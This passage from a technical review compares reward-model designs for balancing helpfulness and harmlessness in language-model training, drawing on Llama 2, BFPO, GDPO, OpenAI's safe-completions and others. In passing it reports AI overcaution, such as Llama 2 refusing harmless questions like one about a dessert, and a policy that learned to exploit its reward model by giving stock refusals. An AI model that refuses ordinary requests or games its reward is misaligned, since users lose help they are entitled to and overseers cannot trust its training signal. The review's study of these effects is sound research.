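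Hou and colleagues found that even the training algorithm affects how far the policy moves from its starting model. They compared PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and uses their scores in place of a value model. GRPO moved the policy much further than PPO did, but the two algorithms had similar benchmark results.

Experiments by Hou and colleagues also suggest that a pooled design might not gain much from extra compute. Most of the improvement came early in policy training, and later training raised the reward with little effect on reasoning benchmarks. With PPO and four responses per prompt, replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion one raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 52.3% to 53.5%. The smaller reward model gave better results on AlignBench, a test closer to general preferences. Hou and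 colleagues suspect that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data.

### Twelve preference models and their control

Williams designed a direct control for the number of models. A fine-tuned language model wrote pairs of responses to HH-RLHF prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair separately on principles such as helpfulness, toxicity, factuality and conciseness. (The paper refers to twelve principles but lists thirteen.) Williams trained a separate preference model (another name for a reward model) on the judgments for each principle. For the single-objective baseline, Williams trained one preference model on judgments made under principles sampled from Anthropic's constitution, a written set of rules for model behavior.

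Most of the preference models were LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared network. The adapters needed no extra memory during policy training, but twelve scoring passes would still raise the compute estimate from 10 units per response to 21.

Twelve models might do better than one simply because their errors partly cancel. If the errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, averaging twelve scores reduces the typical error by 26%. Williams cites work by Coste and colleagues in which conservatively combining several reward models for the same objective nearly eliminated overoptimization. The control was therefore to train twelve preference models on the ordinary single-preference feedback and combine them by the same rules.

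The paper's discussion doesn't report the result of this control. It compares the multi-objective models only with a single preference model, so it doesn't rule out that any twelve models would have done as well. It also doesn't specify whether each control model had its own labels, which matters because the multi-objective design had about twelve judgments for each pair, while the baseline presumably had one.

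Model size is a less likely explanation. Preference models based on GPT-2-medium, combined across the principles, predicted the human choices in HH-RLHF slightly better than a single-objective model based on Llama-2-7B, which has about twenty times as many parameters. Even twelve full copies of GPT-2-medium would together have only about 60% as many parameters as Llama-2-7B. The weighted sum had some advantage because Williams fitted its weights to human preferences that the baseline never used, but rules without fitted weights, such as the median, were about as accurate.

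### Win rates and policy size

Williams then trained policies with PPO and plotted their win rates against the single-objective versions, but did not state the exact values in the text. Crowdworkers preferred the multi-objective Llama-2-7B policy "by a large margin" in 4,238 comparisons. With GPT-2-medium preference models, the multi-objective and single-objective policies were about level in another 4,281 comparisons. The comparisons came from conversations of about five turns, so each total represents roughly 800 conversations, which is still enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

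GPT-4-Turbo also preferred the multi-objective policies. Their win rate was very high for GPT-2-medium and fell as the policies grew, but they still had a clear advantage with Llama-2-7B. At that size, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was about equal to the human win rate plus all the ties, which Williams takes as a sign that GPT-4-Turbo is a reasonable proxy for people. But if ties count as half a win, GPT-4-Turbo favored the multi-objective policy more than the crowdworkers did. For example, if people had chosen that policy in 45% of comparisons and called 25% ties, their win rate would be 57.5%, while GPT-4-Turbo's would be about 70%.

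Williams warns that the method may be less effective at frontier scale. Hou and colleagues found a similar decline in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. In Williams's experiments the preference models usually grew with the policies, so the cause could be different. Larger single models may have learned the mixed criteria better, as the earlier reward-model experiments suggest.

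Williams tested seven combination rules and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the resulting GPT-2-medium policies. The differences were "indistinguishable from noise".

These rules can rank responses very differently when principles conflict. Suppose one response scores 4, 4 and 0.4 on three principles and another scores 2 on all three. The average and the median rank the first response higher, while the lowest score and the geometric mean rank the second higher. The result therefore suggests that such conflicts were rare in the test conversations, or that these small policies couldn't respond to them. GPT-4-Turbo judged only which response was better overall, so a rule could also have changed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without changing the win rate.

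### One network with several outputs

Wen and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed how it learned separate scores. Their models answer questions about images. GPT-4o gave each response a helpfulness and a harmlessness score from −2 to 2, and chose weights to suit the request. For a harmless question, the weights were 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and for an explicitly dangerous one these weights were reversed. The policy should maximize the weighted score.

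They trained three kinds of reward model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The single design has one output for the weighted score. The sequential design first learns helpfulness and harmlessness, then uses a small additional network to combine those two scores into the weighted score. The parallel design has three outputs, which learn helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score together. The table shows accuracy on pairs whose labeled scores differ by at least 2 points.

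| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | not applicable | not applicable | 79.1% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The three designs used the same responses but different labels. The single-output design learned only from weighted scores, while the parallel design also learned from the separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The parallel design's 17-point lead therefore reflects both its additional outputs and the additional information it had about each response.

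Another disadvantage of the sequential design is that its final stage receives the two scores but not the request, so it can't weight them according to the request. A response with a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −2 should score 2 on a harmless question and −2 on a dangerous one, but the final stage has to give it the same score both times. A fixed sum of two specialists' scores has the same problem, as described earlier.

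The parallel design is closer to a pooled reward model than to a separated one, because the policy trains on a single number from a single network and the other outputs only help that network learn. Wen and colleagues didn't test two separate networks, so their results favor separate labels but don't show that separate models are needed.

### The error-ordering theorem

Wen and colleagues also present a theorem on the errors of the three designs. If the reward is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, they conclude that

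$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{parallel}} < \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{single}} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{parallel}} < \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{sequential}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted score. They give the same ordering for the average error in predicted preference probabilities.

The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. The parallel design has all the information in the weighted scores plus the information in the other two sets of labels:

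$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{parallel}} = \mathcal{I}_{\text{single}} + \mathcal{I}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \mathcal{I}_{\text{harmlessness}}.$$

More information allows more precise estimates. In the simplest case, where each label equals one unknown number plus independent noise with a variance of 1, an estimate from 100 labels has a variance of 0.01, and one from 300 has a variance of 0.0033. The theorem therefore mostly shows the value of extra labels, and it doesn't compare designs with the same number of labels.

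The proof also needs stronger assumptions than differentiability. It treats training as maximum-likelihood estimation with enough data for large-sample formulas to apply. It adds up the information from the three kinds of label as if their noise were independent, but the weighted label comes from the other two. With weights of 1 and 0, the weighted label is a copy of the helpfulness label and adds no information.

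The argument for the strict inequality has another gap. Wen and colleagues infer from positively correlated gradients that the extra labels add information about every parameter, but two gradients of (1, 0) are perfectly aligned and provide no information about the second parameter. For preference errors, the proof only lowers an upper bound, which doesn't guarantee that the error itself is lower.

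### Policies trained on the three rewards

Wen and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO. The win rates here compare each trained policy with the starting model on BeaverTails-V, a version of BeaverTails with images.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 13.9% | 29.1% |
| Sequential | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Parallel | 62.7% | 67.9% |

The policy trained on the single output gave stock refusals even to legitimate questions. It had learned to exploit its reward model, so the result may reflect one failed run more than the usual effect of a single output.

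The parallel policy may also have benefited from earlier training in recognizing visual risks. Its scores are identical to those of the full method, which includes this training, and Wen and colleagues don't specify whether the other two policies had it. In a separate test, GRPO without this training reached 58.5% for helpfulness and 65.1% for harmlessness. Both scores are still well above the sequential policy's, but the lead in helpfulness is smaller.

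### Separate labels in one training objective

Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO), a baseline in the preference-vector study, keeps separate labels but needs no reward model. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combine a helpfulness ranking of two responses with a safety label for each. If $s_h$ and $s_l$ are 1 when the more helpful and less helpful responses are safe, and 0 otherwise, the pair gets the target

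$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}s_h - \tfrac{1}{2}s_l - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, there are four possible targets.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

Training then minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_h)\,\pi_0(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_0(y_h)} - \frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $y_h$ is the more helpful response, $y_l$ is the less helpful one, and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. A positive target makes the more helpful response relatively more probable, and a negative target makes it less probable. If both responses are unsafe, the policy therefore learns to favor the less helpful one.

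Zhang and colleagues prove that, with $\alpha = 0$, this objective has the same best policy as reinforcement learning on a product of two scores. The first score is the probability that the response is safe, plus the policy's average safety. The second is the probability that the response is more helpful than another response from the same policy, plus one half. The result requires training pairs sampled from the policy itself, but their experiments used fixed public datasets.

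The proof also tacitly assumes that a response's safety is independent of how it compares on helpfulness. Suppose a policy answers a dangerous request equally often with a refusal and with harmful instructions. Suppose also that the instructions always beat a refusal on helpfulness, and that two responses of the same kind are equally likely to win. The chance that a refusal faces a safe response and beats it on helpfulness is then 0.25, but the proof multiplies the separate probabilities, 0.5 and 0.25, and gets 0.125. The equivalence is therefore least reliable when helpfulness and safety conflict.

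### What BFPO achieved and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness examples and 30,000 safety examples. They measured helpfulness by win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and harmlessness by the share of harmless answers to prompts that invite harmful ones. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss like BFPO's.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
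| DPO, mixed data | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 64.9% |
| BFPO | 13.3% | 95.2% |
| BFPO, $\alpha = 0$ and no balanced batches | 15.6% | 88.8% |

Changing the loss from DPO to IPO on the same mixed data raised harmlessness by 50 points, far more than the further gain from BFPO. BFPO also used equal batches of safety and helpfulness data. Without those batches and with $\alpha$ set to 0, BFPO was more helpful than IPO but slightly less harmless, so balanced sampling and the choice of $\alpha$ account for much of its lead in harmlessness.

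The multi-objective baseline doesn't test two dedicated reward models, because one public reward model scored responses on both objectives. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its scores didn't distinguish the responses well enough.

The BFPO paper claims the same level of safety as methods that rely heavily on human labor, with less than 10% of the computation, human prompting and annotation. Its own training took about 48 GPU hours, half of them for BFPO. The paper compares BFPO with the published Beaver and Llama 2 models, which had different starting models and several rounds of training. The comparison also leaves out the work of producing the labels that BFPO reused, including those in the Peking University safety data.

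In the preference-vector study, BFPO took about one-nineteenth as long to train as Safe RLHF, which supports the compute claim more directly. BFPO also scored lower on both helpfulness and harmlessness, though the scores came from Safe RLHF's own models.

BFPO also makes it easy to vary the balance. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.9 increased harmlessness from 91.7% to 96.7% and lowered helpfulness from 14.1% to 7.2%. A developer can draw a trade-off curve from separate labels without training any reward models. Each policy takes about 24 GPU hours after the initial fine-tuning. Two reward models aren't necessary for a useful trade-off, although they might still give a better one.

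### Normalizing the two scores separately

GRPO offers a different reason to keep two scores. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. With several rewards, developers usually add them up before this step. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward first:

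$$A = \frac{r_1 - \mu_1}{\sigma_1} + \frac{r_2 - \mu_2}{\sigma_2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each reward within the group. They then normalize the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, notes that summing rewards first lets the one with the larger spread dominate. Here are four invented responses to a dangerous request.

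| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 1.10 | −0.39 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −0.37 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −1.46 | −0.76 |

Summing the scores before normalizing favors A, the only harmful response, because the helpfulness scores vary much more than the harmlessness scores. Normalizing each score separately favors B. A fixed weight on harmlessness could correct the result for this group, but the right weight would differ from prompt to prompt. The earlier argument that one reward model can replace a weighted sum doesn't apply here, since a response's advantage depends on the other responses in the group. One network with two outputs could still supply both scores.

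Summing rewards before normalizing them can also hide differences in the size of a gain. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two responses each receive two rewards of 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the responses' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Normalizing each reward separately doubles both advantages in the second case, where one response satisfies both objectives. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this loss of information reward collapse.

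However, separate normalization doesn't resolve a pure conflict, where each response satisfies exactly one of two equally weighted objectives, because the normalized rewards cancel. In one such case with three responses, each reward gives nonzero advantages on its own but their sum is zero, although Liu and colleagues describe the case as giving nonzero advantages.

With learned reward models, the method could also magnify noise. Suppose four answers to an ordinary question have harmlessness scores of 5.00, 5.01, 4.99 and 5.00. After normalization, the second answer gets a harmlessness advantage of 1.41, which is as large as the advantage a real improvement in helpfulness could earn. This might reward needless caution on harmless requests.

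Liu and colleagues tested tool use, mathematics and programming, with rewards for qualities such as correctness, format and length. In five tool-use runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, separate normalization gave higher scores for both correctness and format. In mathematics, it raised accuracy on a competition test by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, while keeping more answers short. Separate normalization adds negligible arithmetic, so runs with equal numbers of steps and responses use nearly equal compute. But it changes the updates, so the runs may still differ in KL divergence. These experiments are promising for any design with two scores, but they don't test helpfulness against harmlessness or include a learned pooled reward.

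Liu and colleagues also found that a policy may concentrate on an easy reward even when a harder one has more weight. They address this with a gate that gives the easier reward only after the harder one passes a threshold. In safety training, such a gate could reward a refusal only when it also meets a standard of usefulness, which is the reverse of a gate that puts safety first.

### Controls that are still missing

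Neither these studies nor the earlier experiments on reward models and policies compare trade-off curves from two separate reward models with all of the following:

- One pooled reward model with twice as many parameters, trained on the same responses and the same total number of labels.
- Two pooled reward models with averaged scores. Williams's control is the closest, but it has no stated result and doesn't measure helpfulness and harmlessness separately.
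- One network with two outputs, trained on exactly the labels that the two separate networks receive.
- A pooled sweep with the same total compute, including reward-model training and discarded runs.
- Policies with the same measured KL divergence, each trained with several random seeds.

Much of this is feasible with modest compute. Testing four designs (two separate reward models and the three alternatives) at five balances with three seeds each would require 60 policies. The MAESTRO study used about nine GPU hours for each of its single-weight Llama-2-7B policies, though with very small reward models. At that rate, all 60 would take about 560 GPU hours, as many as Wen and colleagues used to train one policy.

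## What AI companies report from their own systems

AI companies could afford to run the missing controls, but their reports on finished models seldom include them. The reports are observational evidence of which reward designs companies adopted and how the resulting models behaved. They rarely show how the same model would have behaved with a different design, because companies usually changed the data, safety rules and base model too.

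### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, justify this by citing Anthropic's 2022 finding that the two qualities sometimes conflict, which they reasoned could make it hard for one model to score both well. Annotators made about 1.4 million comparisons, using separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

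Each reward model still learned from both helpfulness and safety comparisons. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from Meta's safety comparisons and from public datasets. The safety model's data were 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and HH-RLHF, and 10% helpfulness comparisons, which were especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

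"Separate" therefore means the models had different parameters and different data mixes. In the terms of Bai and colleagues' mixture experiments, Meta trained two pooled models, one weighted towards helpfulness and the other towards safety. The table shows both models' accuracy on four test sets.

| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
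| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each of Meta's reward models did best on its own kind of comparison. The helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind the safety model on Meta's safety comparisons, while the safety model was 7 points behind on helpfulness. Unlike Bai and colleagues' single-objective models, neither scored below 50% on the other objective.

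These results don't include a reward model trained on all the data from both objectives, but the helpfulness model is a rough substitute. It averaged 63.0% accuracy on Meta's two test sets. Using the helpfulness model on the helpfulness test set and the safety model on the safety test set would raise the average to 63.9%, so adding the safety model gains less than a percentage point.

The safety model had a larger advantage over the helpfulness model when annotators had rated one response significantly better on safety. On these pairs, the safety model preferred the wrong response 5.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on such distinct pairs matters most for improving the policy.

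Some of the safety model's advantage came from extra labels, which a pooled model could also have learned from. Annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, and the safety model's loss had an additional term for these labels. Without that term, its accuracy on Meta's safety set was 63.7%, and its lead over the helpfulness model fell from 1.7 points to 0.9. The term also raised the share of unsafe responses the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, at a cut-off of 0.5.

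### How Llama 2's gate chooses a score

For the first four versions of the chat model, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring one. It then added PPO, with a gate that picks one of the two scores for each response:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15, \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The tag marks prompts that might draw an unsafe response. Meta then converted the chosen score to log-odds and standardized it to make training more stable.

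Touvron and colleagues report that an explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Under the formula, the response's reward is 0.98 if the prompt has no tag and 0.21 if it has one. If its safety score were 0.14, the reward would be 0.14 with or without a tag.

With the gate, a developer doesn't have to decide how much helpfulness should offset a given amount of harm, but unsafe responses can still get through. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe responses scored above it. If the prompt had no tag, those responses would receive the helpfulness score.

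The gate also compares scores that measure different things. On an untagged prompt, for example, a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.07 gets a lower reward than an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14.

### More safety data and more false refusals

Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affects the chat model. It fine-tuned six versions on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples, each with a different share, from 0% to 100%, of about 100,000 safety samples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose considerably and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

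Although the average stayed steady, the model increasingly refused harmless requests that looked dangerous. On 210 such prompts written by Meta, false refusals rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to about 57. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, they rose from 0.006% to only 0.05%.

One harmless question was what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The version without safety data wrongly described it as a spicy Thai dish, and its answer scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The version with all the safety data declined to comment and warned against sexual activity with a pan, and its answer scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. Under the gate's formula, the refusal would earn the higher reward if the question had a safety tag (0.92 against 0.53) and the lower reward if it didn't (0.07 against 0.18). Accurate tagging can therefore matter as much as accurate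 reward models.

This experiment changed the policy's fine-tuning data and kept the reward models fixed. It shows a downside of adding safety data, but not whether one reward model would have produced more false refusals than two.

### OpenAI's product of two scores

Earlier OpenAI models, such as o3, learned to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of this approach. o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused when a request for the same information was worded slightly more suspiciously.

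For GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded the safety and helpfulness of the answer itself, multiplying the two scores:

$$r = h \times s.$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a serious violation, and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, can be high either because the answer does what the user asked or because it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

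Here are invented scores for four answers to a dangerous request, with the average of the two scores for comparison.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Instructions without key details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| General safety guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

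Both rules rank the general guidance first, but the product penalizes one-sided answers much more. The full instructions get a reward of 0 despite their perfect helpfulness score, and the bare refusal gets only 0.10 despite its perfect safety score. Under the product, extra safety also adds more reward when the answer is more helpful. Raising the safety score by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the reward for the incomplete instructions, but would add only 0.01 for an answer as unhelpful as the bare refusal.

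Multiplying the two scores doesn't give safety absolute priority, however. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.7 would get a reward of 0.70, more than the fully compliant guidance. To prevent this, the safety model has to sharply lower the score for even minor violations.

### Safe-completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. Both models in the controlled pair used a training setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, but one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

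An automated grader scored each model's answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point (on a scale from 1 to 4) on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

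The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the grading scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3. Safe-completion training directly rewards adding such advice and alternatives. The grader also scored helpfulness only for safe answers, so the two models' averages cover different sets of answers.

In a more independent assessment, three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The helpfulness figures are the share of comparisons each model won, not counting ties.

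| Pair | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

When reviewers had a preference on helpfulness, they chose the safe-completion model about 64% of the time in both pairs. Both pairs share the change in safety training, so it probably explains most of that preference. Safe-completion training also reduced the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the other.

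The controlled pair is good evidence that safe-completions work better than OpenAI's refusal training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separate scores because the training goal and the supervised fine-tuning examples also changed. Refusal training rewards a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse, while safe-completion training rewards the most useful answer that the policy allows. The new examples taught the safe-completion model a third option besides complying or refusing, which was to give general guidance without dangerous details.

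A suitable control would be a single grader trained to predict the product $h \times s$ directly, used with the same fine-tuning examples and content policy. Yuan and colleagues also tested only one version of each design in the controlled pair, so they compared two points rather than two trade-off curves.

### A single general reward model in Rufus-Air

Some developers still use one general reward model, as Amazon did for Rufus-Air. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight training stages for an open model with 106 billion parameters. Most of the earlier reinforcement learning used rewards that are hard to exploit, such as tests of whether code works. The last stage trained the model to give concise, helpful and harmless answers, using scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly available reward model.

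The policy was trained on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but none of its preference labels, so the dataset's distinction between helpfulness and harmlessness did not affect the training. The reward was the general model's score, minus a penalty for excessive length when that score was positive.

The last stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks that Chang and colleagues monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. None of their benchmarks measures safety or over-refusal, so the results can't show whether the policy became more harmless. They chose a public reward model partly to make the work reproducible. They didn't test separate reward models.

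### Separate graders and teachers in Beam

Reflection, an American AI company, combined several kinds of reward for its open-weight model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company trained one "teacher" model for coding, reasoning and tool use, and another for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. It then merged them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns from the teachers' predictions.

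The second teacher had different graders for different tasks. On safety tasks, a judge of refusal behavior supplied the reward for both harmful and harmless requests, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. For a jailbreak, the judge received the intent behind the disguised request, and for a task with tools, it received the earlier conversation and the unsafe action. Other tasks used automatic checks, written criteria or reward models calibrated to human judgements.

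This arrangement separates rewards by task. On safety tasks, one grader discourages both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, as a pooled design does. However, the grader receives information about the request that an ordinary reward model would have to infer. The choice of grader, like Llama 2's safety tag, depends on someone classifying the task correctly.

On Reflection's own conversational safety test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* places this result on the observed Pareto frontier. Being on the frontier is a modest achievement by itself, because the model that refuses the most harmful requests is always on it, however many harmless requests it also refuses. The report gives no result for a Beam model trained with a different combination of safety rewards.

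It does include a formula for how reinforcement learning spreads a behavior. If the behavior appears in a share $\pi$ of responses, and its reward is $g$ standard deviations above that of the alternatives, its log-odds $L$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2kg\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $k$ is a constant that depends on the training setup. Reflection estimated $k$ from one run. With a related formula for the reward itself, it then predicted the gains in individual reward components across 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

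OpenAI's fine-tuning examples may have mattered as much as its product of scores. Under the formula, for the same reward advantage, the log-odds of a behavior found in half of responses grow over five times as fast as those of one found in 5%. The safe-completion model had learned to give general guidance before reinforcement learning began. A refusal-trained model might give such answers so rarely that the new reward would take much longer to make them common.
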